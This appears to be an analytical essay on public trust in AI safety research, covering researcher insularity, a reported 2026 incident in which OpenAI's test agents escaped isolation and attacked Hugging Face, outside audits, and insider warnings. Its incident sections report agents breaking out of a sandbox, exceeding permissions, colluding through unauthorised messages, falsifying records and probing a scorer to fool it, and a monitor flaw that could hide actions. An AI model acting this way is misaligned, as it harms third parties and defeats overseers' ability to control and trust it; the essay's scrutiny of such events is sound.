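Journals and conferences ask other specialists to criticise a paper before accepting it. Some AI safety researchers publish mainly, or at least first, on LessWrong, a forum for a community devoted to improving human reasoning, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum.

Researchers can share work faster on forums than through conferences or journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. By then, the model that a paper is about may have been replaced by its developer. The forums also offer quick, detailed discussion that researchers rarely get from a journal.

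Peer review in computer science is also often poor. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them were having ChatGPT write their reviews that ICML, a major machine learning conference, published a statement condemning it. Mainstream researchers also routinely post their papers before review, so safety researchers are unusual mainly in that some of them never submit their work. In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that researchers outside universities had given him for not submitting their work. Some didn't know how to write a machine learning paper, some were too busy or didn't want to, and others said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

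That last reason makes sense for someone who only needs to persuade colleagues, but it doesn't help readers outside the group, and the forums don't help them much either. To join the Alignment Forum, a person must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough. LessWrong also carries posts on subjects such as transhumanism and eugenics, and Krueger has warned that some established academics think its users are very confident and know very little.

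Transformer argues that peer review, credentials and long training earn scientists public trust, and that AI safety researchers gave up this inherited legitimacy when they built their own system. It cites Pew's finding that most Americans have confidence in scientists, but Pew didn't ask about peer review, and few people check where a paper appeared. The damage probably reaches the public indirectly. A reporter who can't assess a technical claim may ask whether a journal accepted it, and a professor she calls for comment may dismiss a forum post without reading it. Goldman's layperson then has one fewer appraisal from outside the group.

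AI companies review their researchers' papers. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked drafts for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Readers of the published papers can't tell what the company removed.

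### The comparison with ape-language research

Outside reviewers are especially useful when everyone in a field expects the same result. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who see a danger of such shared expectations in studies of scheming, where an AI system hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. They compare these studies to research on ape language in the 1970s. Several teams had taught chimpanzees to sign and believed the animals were using language. One team later reviewed recordings of its chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that he was mostly imitating his teachers or responding to their prompts.

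The critics accept that most safety researchers are sincerely worried about AI, but see this worry as part of the problem because it may lead researchers to read too much into behaviour that looks like rebellion. They add that most papers reporting scheming come from a small, overlapping group of authors who had already argued that AI could soon match or surpass people. If one of them misreads a result, the others may well misread it the same way.

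Suppose researchers tell a model to achieve its goal at all costs, and it disables the software that monitors it. Someone who expects scheming may see an attempt to escape oversight, while another person may think the model was following instructions, much as Nim took his cues from his teachers. The researchers could settle the matter by repeating the test with milder instructions, and a sceptical reviewer would probably insist on it.

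The critics want more rigour because they take the risk seriously. Since they wrote, OpenAI's agents have attacked a real company without permission, so observers aren't imagining all such behaviour. The criticism still applies to explanations of the behaviour, because it is usually much easier to establish what an AI agent did than why it did it.

### How often safety and ethics researchers work together

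Co-authorship records allow a more exact test of insularity. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller found that among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same field, either AI safety or AI ethics. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that matched keywords for either field and passed a second check by a language model. They scored each paper by its mix of safety and ethics keywords, and each author by their papers.

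A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that about 51% of links would have stayed within a field if researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field. The gap between this and the observed share is large, but the method produces some of it, because a safety paper written by two people both links them and pushes each of them towards the safety category. Specialists in other subjects probably also write mostly with colleagues in their own field, and the study doesn't examine any other pair of fields for comparison.

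Roytburg and Miller also call the connections between the two fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the fields. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors. A better sign of separation is that chains of up to five links connected only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

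Ethics researchers were nearly as closed as safety researchers. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author, compared with 68.2% for ethics. This makes it harder to treat insularity as peculiar to AI safety.

The study covers only conference proceedings, so it leaves out people who publish only on LessWrong, who are some of the people critics have most in mind. It also doesn't measure how separate safety researchers are from mainstream machine learning, and nobody appears to have published such a measurement. Somebody could make one from the same conference records by counting how many of the safety researchers' co-authors had never written about safety.

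Relations between the two fields vary more than a single percentage suggests. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites a review by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who found that researchers in the two fields may confront one another, ignore one another, coexist but work separately, or look for common problems. The paper also reports that AI safety has broadened in response to criticism that it was ideologically homogeneous, and now includes technical work on governance.

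### Why the ties formed and whom they help

Safety researchers kept to themselves partly because they had little support from other academics. Krueger told Transformer that, until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone is "trying to recruit you to their religion". A student who took the subject seriously would have struggled to find a supervisor or a grant elsewhere, so members of the community provided these for one another. They worked almost alone for close to a decade, in a field so small that nearly everyone came to know each other.

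Close ties also save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for his team, said he has to investigate a stranger but can message someone he knows. Saving time matters a great deal to people who expect superintelligent AI within ten years. Friends at different organisations can share information that would take months to appear in print.

This defence is better at explaining how the network formed than at justifying keeping it closed. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in universities, and applications to one training programme have risen about twentyfold in three years. Organisations that still prefer to hire acquaintances are passing over people with different assumptions and different friends.

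Sociologists distinguish bonding ties, which hold a group together, from bridging ties, which connect it to outsiders. Bonding ties build trust inside AI safety. If a METR researcher has shared a house with an OpenAI researcher for years, she has good reason to trust his account of an experiment. A nurse in Ohio who knows neither of them has no such reason, and if she reads about their friendship, she may reasonably trust METR's verdict on OpenAI a little less.

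Bonding ties can also keep people in a group whose ideas they doubt. Ahmed told Hendrix that she used to meet people wearing effective altruism merchandise who didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. These ties also leave less room for acquaintances outside the group. If 200 of a researcher's 600 acquaintances work in AI, only 400 people outside the field can ask her what her colleagues are like.

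Publicity reaches far more outsiders, but it doesn't give them anyone to ask. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimates that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety. Such lists name researchers but don't show readers how other specialists regard them. Ahmed also objects to philanthropic money placing journalists in major newsrooms, and worries that readers will mistake the community's views for a consensus among experts.

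A bridging tie could be a co-author in another department or a reviewer with no friends in the field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes rules that would make such people more useful. Researchers would have to share the materials behind their results and disclose what happened when testers tried to break their systems, so that strangers could challenge their claims. The nurse still couldn't check the work herself, but a sceptical professor at her local university could, and she is much more likely to know someone who knows him.

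## What OpenAI disclosed after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and who checked it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told the agents to attack it, and OpenAI didn't realise they were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

The nurse in Ohio can't investigate such an event, and the sceptical professor at her local university can do so only if OpenAI gives him the records. Both had to rely largely on what OpenAI chose to publish and on the people it let in to check.

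### How the story came out

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. It reported that an autonomous AI system had run the attack from start to finish. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events but couldn't tell which model powered the agents or who was running them.

According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that they were probably responsible and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public.

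OpenAI's quick disclosure, which took one day, would be better evidence of candour if nobody else had known about the attack. But Hugging Face had already announced it, reported it to law enforcement and brought in forensic specialists, so somebody might have traced it to OpenAI anyway.

OpenAI (2026) was also wrong about the motive, initially reporting that the agents had broken in to obtain the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research later investigated and found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and had broken in mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. This is more worrying if the concern is deception, because the agents were trying to hide how they got the answers. OpenAI had called its findings preliminary, though, and if it had waited until it was certain, it would have told people nothing for five weeks.

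Hugging Face disclosed more than OpenAI did during those weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about the attack because the investigation was still under way. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem, to which OpenAI contributed. Fortune noted that OpenAI's own update was seven bullet points.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a full technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both contain embarrassing admissions. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a run of the same test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than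 a day before the break-in, but it hadn't been monitoring these tests that way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights another admission, that training had sometimes rewarded agents for similar cheating.

Companies have little reason to invent failures like these, so the admissions are easier to believe than reassurances would be. The list may still be incomplete. Forlini noticed, for example, that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents.

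### What the outside investigators could check

The main outside check came from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

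The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had contacted one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents went ahead even though they recognised the attack was outside their task. Some also tried to falsify the records of their actions because they expected the scorer to read them. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though all the ones they found were small experiments.

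Since OpenAI had supplied the transcripts, the investigators tested whether it had supplied enough of them. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From the matches, they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To its credit, OpenAI provided the larger set after they pointed out the gaps. But the original plan was a single two-day visit, and a report written then would have used a much poorer sample.

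The investigators also could not run the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves. OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded May, when the unauthorised messages began, and the week after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

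Under the agreed terms, METR and Redwood did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its investigation or its planned fixes. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI's admissions about missed warnings may matter most to someone deciding whether to trust the company, but the METR and Redwood report can't confirm them.

The three investigators had six days to review over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They could not read them all, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and often accepted the attacking agents' view of their own actions. Wijk called the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.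 The investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, though the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they admit that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. METR's social ties to the AI companies are another reason for readers to want a second opinion.

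The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI. State authorities are more independent and can investigate without the company's invitation. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI by late August. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This allegation, which OpenAI can contest in court, concerns a possible wider pattern, a question the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover.

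### The slower disclosure in Australia

OpenAI was much less open about another case, in which its agents gained access to an Australian government website connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In July, the company had told the public that it would continue to notify the owners of affected services directly. It learned of the Australian case in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, between ten days and almost six weeks later. At a hearing on 6 October, it conceded that its response had not been good enough.

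The obvious difference is that Hugging Face had already gone public, while the Australian government didn't know there was anything to be told. Two cases can't establish that outside pressure made OpenAI faster, and the company may simply have had too many incidents to sort through by August. Still, how it behaved when it controlled the timing should count for more in judging its openness.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many cases remain undisclosed. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, told the Indian Express that he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. Voluntary reporting also makes it hard to compare companies. A company that reports three incidents may be more careless than one that reports none, or it may have looked harder and been more honest about what it found.

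### Whether openness raises trust

Most Americans in Pew's 2019 survey said public data and independent review made them trust research findings more. But most also said they trusted industry-funded findings less, and an AI company's safety report is industry research on the company's own product.

In *Open science and public trust in science* (2022), Rosman and colleagues tested whether scientists in Germany earn more trust by publishing their data, materials and code. A survey of 504 people and an experiment with another 588 both gave some support to the idea, though the experimental results were less consistent. The researchers found no evidence that openness makes up for the harm that private funding does to trust. If the same holds for AI, OpenAI could publish far more and still face much of the suspicion caused by its commercial interests.

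No published experiment appears to have tested how people react when an AI company discloses a safety failure. The closest research is on news organisations that disclose their use of AI. Several experiments have found a "transparency dilemma", in which people want the disclosure but trust the source less once they have it. This gives AI companies a reason to worry that disclosing a failure could reduce trust in them.

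In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read short news articles with no label, one line about the use of AI, or a detailed paragraph that also mentioned review by a human editor. Trust and willingness to subscribe fell only with the detailed label, yet about two-thirds said they preferred it.

Participants could also spend a token to see an article's source, and they believed their tokens were limited. They checked sources more often when they saw a one-line label, and more often still when the label was detailed. So disclosure made people read more carefully, even when it led the news outlet to lose subscribers.

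The study had only 40 participants, so the exact pattern may not hold up in a larger one. The general effect has more support. Prajod and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people rated headlines as less accurate when they were labeled AI-generated, even if the headlines were true. In another experiment they review, listing an article's sources reduced the loss of trust.

The comparison with AI companies is loose. A news outlet that labels an article discloses a method that some readers dislike, while OpenAI disclosed a failure that harmed another company, and it ought to lose some trust for that failure. Someone who learns that OpenAI staff saw warning signs in May has good reason to think less of the company's competence, but might also think better of its honesty for admitting it.

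A reader of an unlabelled article may never find out that AI helped to write it. But once Hugging Face had announced the attack, OpenAI could not expect its role to stay hidden, and people might have trusted the company even less if a journalist had exposed that role. A useful experiment would therefore compare people who learn about an incident from the company with people who learn about it from someone else.

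METR's report contains a small example of the dilemma. Its investigators volunteered that concern about being invited back had affected their editing, and some readers will trust them a little less for it. An evaluator who felt the same pressure and kept quiet would lose no trust, so candour is a disadvantage unless outsiders can find out what other evaluators are hiding.

### Why people need someone else to read the reports

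METR and Redwood's report is 91 pages long, and OpenAI's is nearly 40. Few members of the public will read either, and fewer could tell whether a transcript search had missed something. Most will rely on summaries by reporters, who will themselves rely on specialists.

Computer security works in much the same way. People who bank online seldom understand encryption, but they benefit when specialists find and publish flaws, usually after giving the developer time to fix them. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) argue that AI needs similar public trust mechanisms, especially where people can't avoid the technology. They think ordinary users can benefit from transparency without understanding it or even demanding it.

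The analogy is imperfect because anyone with the right skills can study a published encryption method, but only a few people can study an unreleased AI model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing more can't solve this, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many relevant details confidential. They propose that outside experts audit the confidential evidence and publish conclusions others can rely on, much as financial auditors do. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get more work if companies adopted the idea.

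An audit needs access to whatever could show that the company is wrong. According to The Decoder, METR says that investigators should be able to run every model involved in an incident, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. At OpenAI, METR's researchers could interview staff and read transcripts, but they couldn't run the main model, and the training that produced its behaviour was outside their remit.

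Auditors also need independence. Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties, and want people to wait before moving between a company and its auditor. They also want standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for the most accommodating auditor. Long waiting periods could be difficult because the field is small and many of the people who can test advanced models learned to do it at the companies.

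Even a completely independent auditor may lack the necessary methods. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt admitting, after the Hugging Face investigation, that there are no good approaches yet for overseeing groups of AI agents. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show readers how much to trust an audit. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The highest level, at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, isn't feasible yet.

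Finally, auditors must be free to publish what they find. METR and Redwood had more of this freedom in the Hugging Face investigation than in an overlapping project, a pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents that ran from 21 July to 11 August. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove confidential information, but the investigators could tell readers if it had removed anything important. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the pilot reviewers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary in October, but the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

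OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The review may have made OpenAI's systems safer, but it gives the public little reason to believe the flaws are gone. People who read that "independent experts" examined a company will rarely know whether the audit gave outsiders much evidence of safety or mainly helped the company improve it.

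### What companies and governments have set up since

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with about as much access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, both companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement whose signatories accept independent outside audits. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that companies still have considerable control over what the evaluators see and report.

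Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table combines the tasks and limits that ITPro, Mother Jones and Tom's Guide report.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | How Anthropic trains and deploys its models | Anthropic pays for the work, and the two firms already run a joint business group |
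| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to and can withhold some information |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
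| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, and the extent of the "deep access" is vague |

Accenture's position makes it hard to regard as independent. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs.

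Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, considers the company's arrangements too restricted to count as independent. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and thinks their work will be valuable, but he agrees that the terms fall short of the access Altman promised.

Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are better for the public than those of the summer's pilot review. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether it was trivial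 or alarming.

As of December 2026, these arrangements are too new to judge by their results. Apollo's team of six is due to spend four months at OpenAI, so it probably won't finish before March 2027. The accord also gives the public no way to force a company to accept an audit, although Quinnipiac found broad public support for independent safety standards. Illinois has passed an audit law, and a legal duty is harder to abandon than a pledge. Even a compulsory audit would be of little use to the nurse in Ohio if the company chose what the auditor saw and which findings it published.

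## Public warnings from researchers inside AI companies

Outside evaluators see what an AI company chooses to show them, while its employees see its work from the inside. In the summer and autumn of 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies publicly called for a way to slow down the technology they were building. Everyone else had to judge whether they were sincere and whether they were right.

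### From the July letter to Amodei's essay

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024, according to The Hill, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies, six of them anonymous, protested in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

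The letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI told the public that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories at launch included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. They didn't ask for a slowdown, and Fortune (2026) explains that the tools were for use if one ever became necessary.

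Six weeks later, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his posts on X, in which he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

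Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what they believed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said that current models pose no such threat, but that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads scalable oversight at Anthropic, also backed Coxon, writing in a personal capacity.

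In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wanted embedded evaluators in each company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments.

Hubinger and Marks are alignment researchers, but Coxon isn't, and most people who signed the letter can't be either. Olson counted about 373 safety staff at four leading companies, so even if all of them had signed, they would have made up only a third of the signatories.

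Coxon said his colleagues were afraid, which he was well placed to know, and Hubinger then confirmed it under his own name. Coxon's position helped him less in judging whether AI will cause extinction, because that depends on systems nobody has built. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejects the label of whistleblower, saying he revealed no company secrets and only repeated in public what researchers say in private.

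### Why a costly warning is more credible

A warning is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker has to give up something that an insincere person would not, such as money, a job or friends. Economists call this costly signalling. Michael Spence developed the idea in the 1970s to explain why employers might value a degree even if the student had learned nothing useful, since less able students would find it harder to get one.

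For a warning, let C be what it costs the speaker. Let S be what a sincere speaker hopes to gain, including the relief of having told people, and let I be what an insincere speaker hopes to gain, such as attention. The warning separates the two kinds of speaker when

I < C < S

Insincere people will also give public warnings if doing so requires little sacrifice, but even sincere people will keep quiet if it requires too much, which was the complaint in the 2024 letter.

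People differ in what they will give up, so a personal sacrifice is usually evidence that a speaker is sincere, but not proof. One resignation can be stronger evidence of a person's sincerity than a signature on a letter, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that 2% of employees who fear extinction would resign and publicly say they fear it, but only 0.1% of other employees would. A public resignation is then 20 times as likely from a fearful employee, so a reader who began with even odds on the speaker's sincerity should end up about 95% confident. If 40% of fearful employees and 20% of the others would sign a letter that their employer supports, a signature is only twice as likely from a fearful employee, and the same reader should end up about 67% confident.

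Someone who is clearly sincere can still be wrong. In Seyd's terms, making a personal sacrifice is evidence of integrity, and perhaps of benevolence, but hardly of competence.

### What each warning cost

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, or become his to keep. He could have avoided that loss by waiting until November to post the same message. Researchers who had resigned from Google over safety had worked there for years and had presumably kept their shares. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* treats this difference as the reason Coxon's warning is hard to dismiss.

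The sacrifice had limits. Outsiders don't know what the shares he gave up were worth, and he still owns equity in OpenAI. A mathematician with his experience could also find other well-paid work. He gained attention too, as his post had over 115 million views within about a day. But if he had wanted only fame, he could have waited two months, kept the shares, and still received most of that attention, so I think his sincerity is fairly well established.

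Signing the July letter was much less risky for most people, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list from launch day, lists 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Those from Google and Meta may have taken more of a risk, since the reported endorsements came from the other two companies.

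Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 signed anonymously. Some may have feared their managers, and others may have wanted to avoid abuse online. Either way, about a quarter of the signatories thought that signing by name could harm them. But an anonymous signature is weaker evidence for the public, because nobody can question the signatory or hold them to it later. The letter matters mainly because so many people signed it, which makes it less plausible that Coxon was just an unusually anxious employee.

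Amodei risked annoying investors and the Trump administration, but he kept his job and his company. The main sacrifice in his proposal, slower progress, would also fall on his competitors, and only if they or their governments agreed. But Anthropic did not wait for anyone else before promising to admit embedded evaluators. The essay's credibility depends on what the company does afterwards. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. Such steps are good evidence of sincerity if they delay a model or lose the company a customer, but much weaker evidence if Anthropic would have taken them anyway.

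Hubinger gave up no money or position, but his statement is credible because part of it went against his employer's interests. A company preparing to sell shares gets no obvious benefit from its head of alignment science announcing that it has no plan for the hardest part of the problem. The admission could help him get more staff and computing power, though, so it wasn't entirely against his own interests.

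Researchers who gave these warnings did not necessarily lose friends over them. In the close community that Transformer describes, many people already worry about advanced AI, so someone who shares that worry fits in. An Anthropic researcher who announced that the danger was imaginary might have a more awkward time with colleagues.

### Whether the warnings are really advertising

Critics think these warnings serve the companies. Saying that a product might end civilisation implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had already confidentially submitted a draft filing for a public share offering when Amodei's essay appeared. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of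 the IPO" among the interpretations of the essay, although he chooses to take Amodei at his word. Quartz had read an earlier essay by Amodei partly as a "positioning statement".

Another objection is that a slowdown would benefit the leading companies. Two American companies dominate the most advanced work, and limits on progress could make it harder for others to catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China. His plan would therefore hold back foreign competitors in particular. Some AI enthusiasts suspect that Coxon's resignation was part of a plot to win rules that favour the biggest companies.

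Critics also speak of safety-washing, by analogy with greenwashing, when a company talks about safety to improve its reputation without changing what it does. The July letter is open to this charge because its signatories acknowledged that no company could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. That may be true, but it also gives each of them a reason to carry on.

The criticism can hold even if nobody is lying. A company could hire people who are truly frightened and encourage them to speak when their fears suit its strategy. Proof that Hubinger or Amodei is sincere would not rebut this version of the criticism.

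Coxon's case fits the advertising theory badly. He gave up his stake in Anthropic, criticised the company and called for costly measures such as a temporary ban on improving models. He also claimed that senior people sound calmer in the press than in private, the opposite of what one would expect from hype. As for whether there was a plot, he told the Hindustan Times that he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. Some of them, including researchers at non-profits, quickly spread his statements. Alberto considers it irrelevant whether anyone orchestrated the campaign. That seems right about the danger itself, but coordination matters to a reader counting endorsements, because people from one network are not independent witnesses.

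Amodei writes that he was working on the risks of AI in 2016, before he had a company or a product to sell. That makes it unlikely that he invented his worries for marketing, but it doesn't explain why he published in September. Rules that favour large companies can also protect the public. Safety testing helps established drug companies by making new medicines expensive to launch, but few people would abolish it for that reason.

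The safety-washing charge is strongest against the letter and the essay, because both left the companies free to continue while they waited for others, and weakest against Coxon, who stopped doing the work.

Many Americans were already suspicious of the companies' motives. CBS News (2026) and YouGov surveyed 2,064 adults between 13 and 15 May, two months before the letter, and asked why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine and to make everyday tasks easier. Since these were all majorities of the same sample, some people must have attributed both good and bad motives to the companies.

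The poll was about promoting AI, so it doesn't show how people interpret warnings. Someone who believes the companies want power could take Amodei's call for rules as another attempt to get it. But the same person might find a warning more convincing because it seems to confirm their suspicions. Later polls found wide support for a slowdown, which people could favour without trusting the executives who proposed it.

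### Whether the best-known voices represent the profession

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed AI researchers to find out whether the public debate reflects their views. They emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had posted AI papers to a preprint site between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, or about 4% of the people invited.

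They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted each of the 3,718 written answers into up to three categories.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Development of superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only 3% put existential risk first. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this figure is incomplete because a larger group worried about control or alignment. Adding the last three rows gives at most 9.4%, and less if some answers fell into more than one row, so most researchers still named something else.

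But the question measured only what worried people most. Someone might give extinction a 2% chance, which is alarming, and still name misinformation because it is already happening. That could explain why more than three-quarters of the experts in Field's much smaller survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The respondents were more positive about AI than the public. About 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In the team's comparison survey of the British public, from 2023, the figures were 57% and 28%. Coxon is therefore probably not a typical AI researcher, or would not have been in 2024. The survey took place two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and some respondents may have changed their minds since. O'Donovan and colleagues also expect that people interested in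 such questions were more likely to answer.

The survey doesn't report separate results for alignment researchers or for staff at the leading AI companies. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and they included people who apply AI in other sciences. Karanam found that about the same share named existential risk in academia as in industry. This doesn't support the idea that the fear comes from companies in general, though Anthropic and OpenAI could be exceptions.

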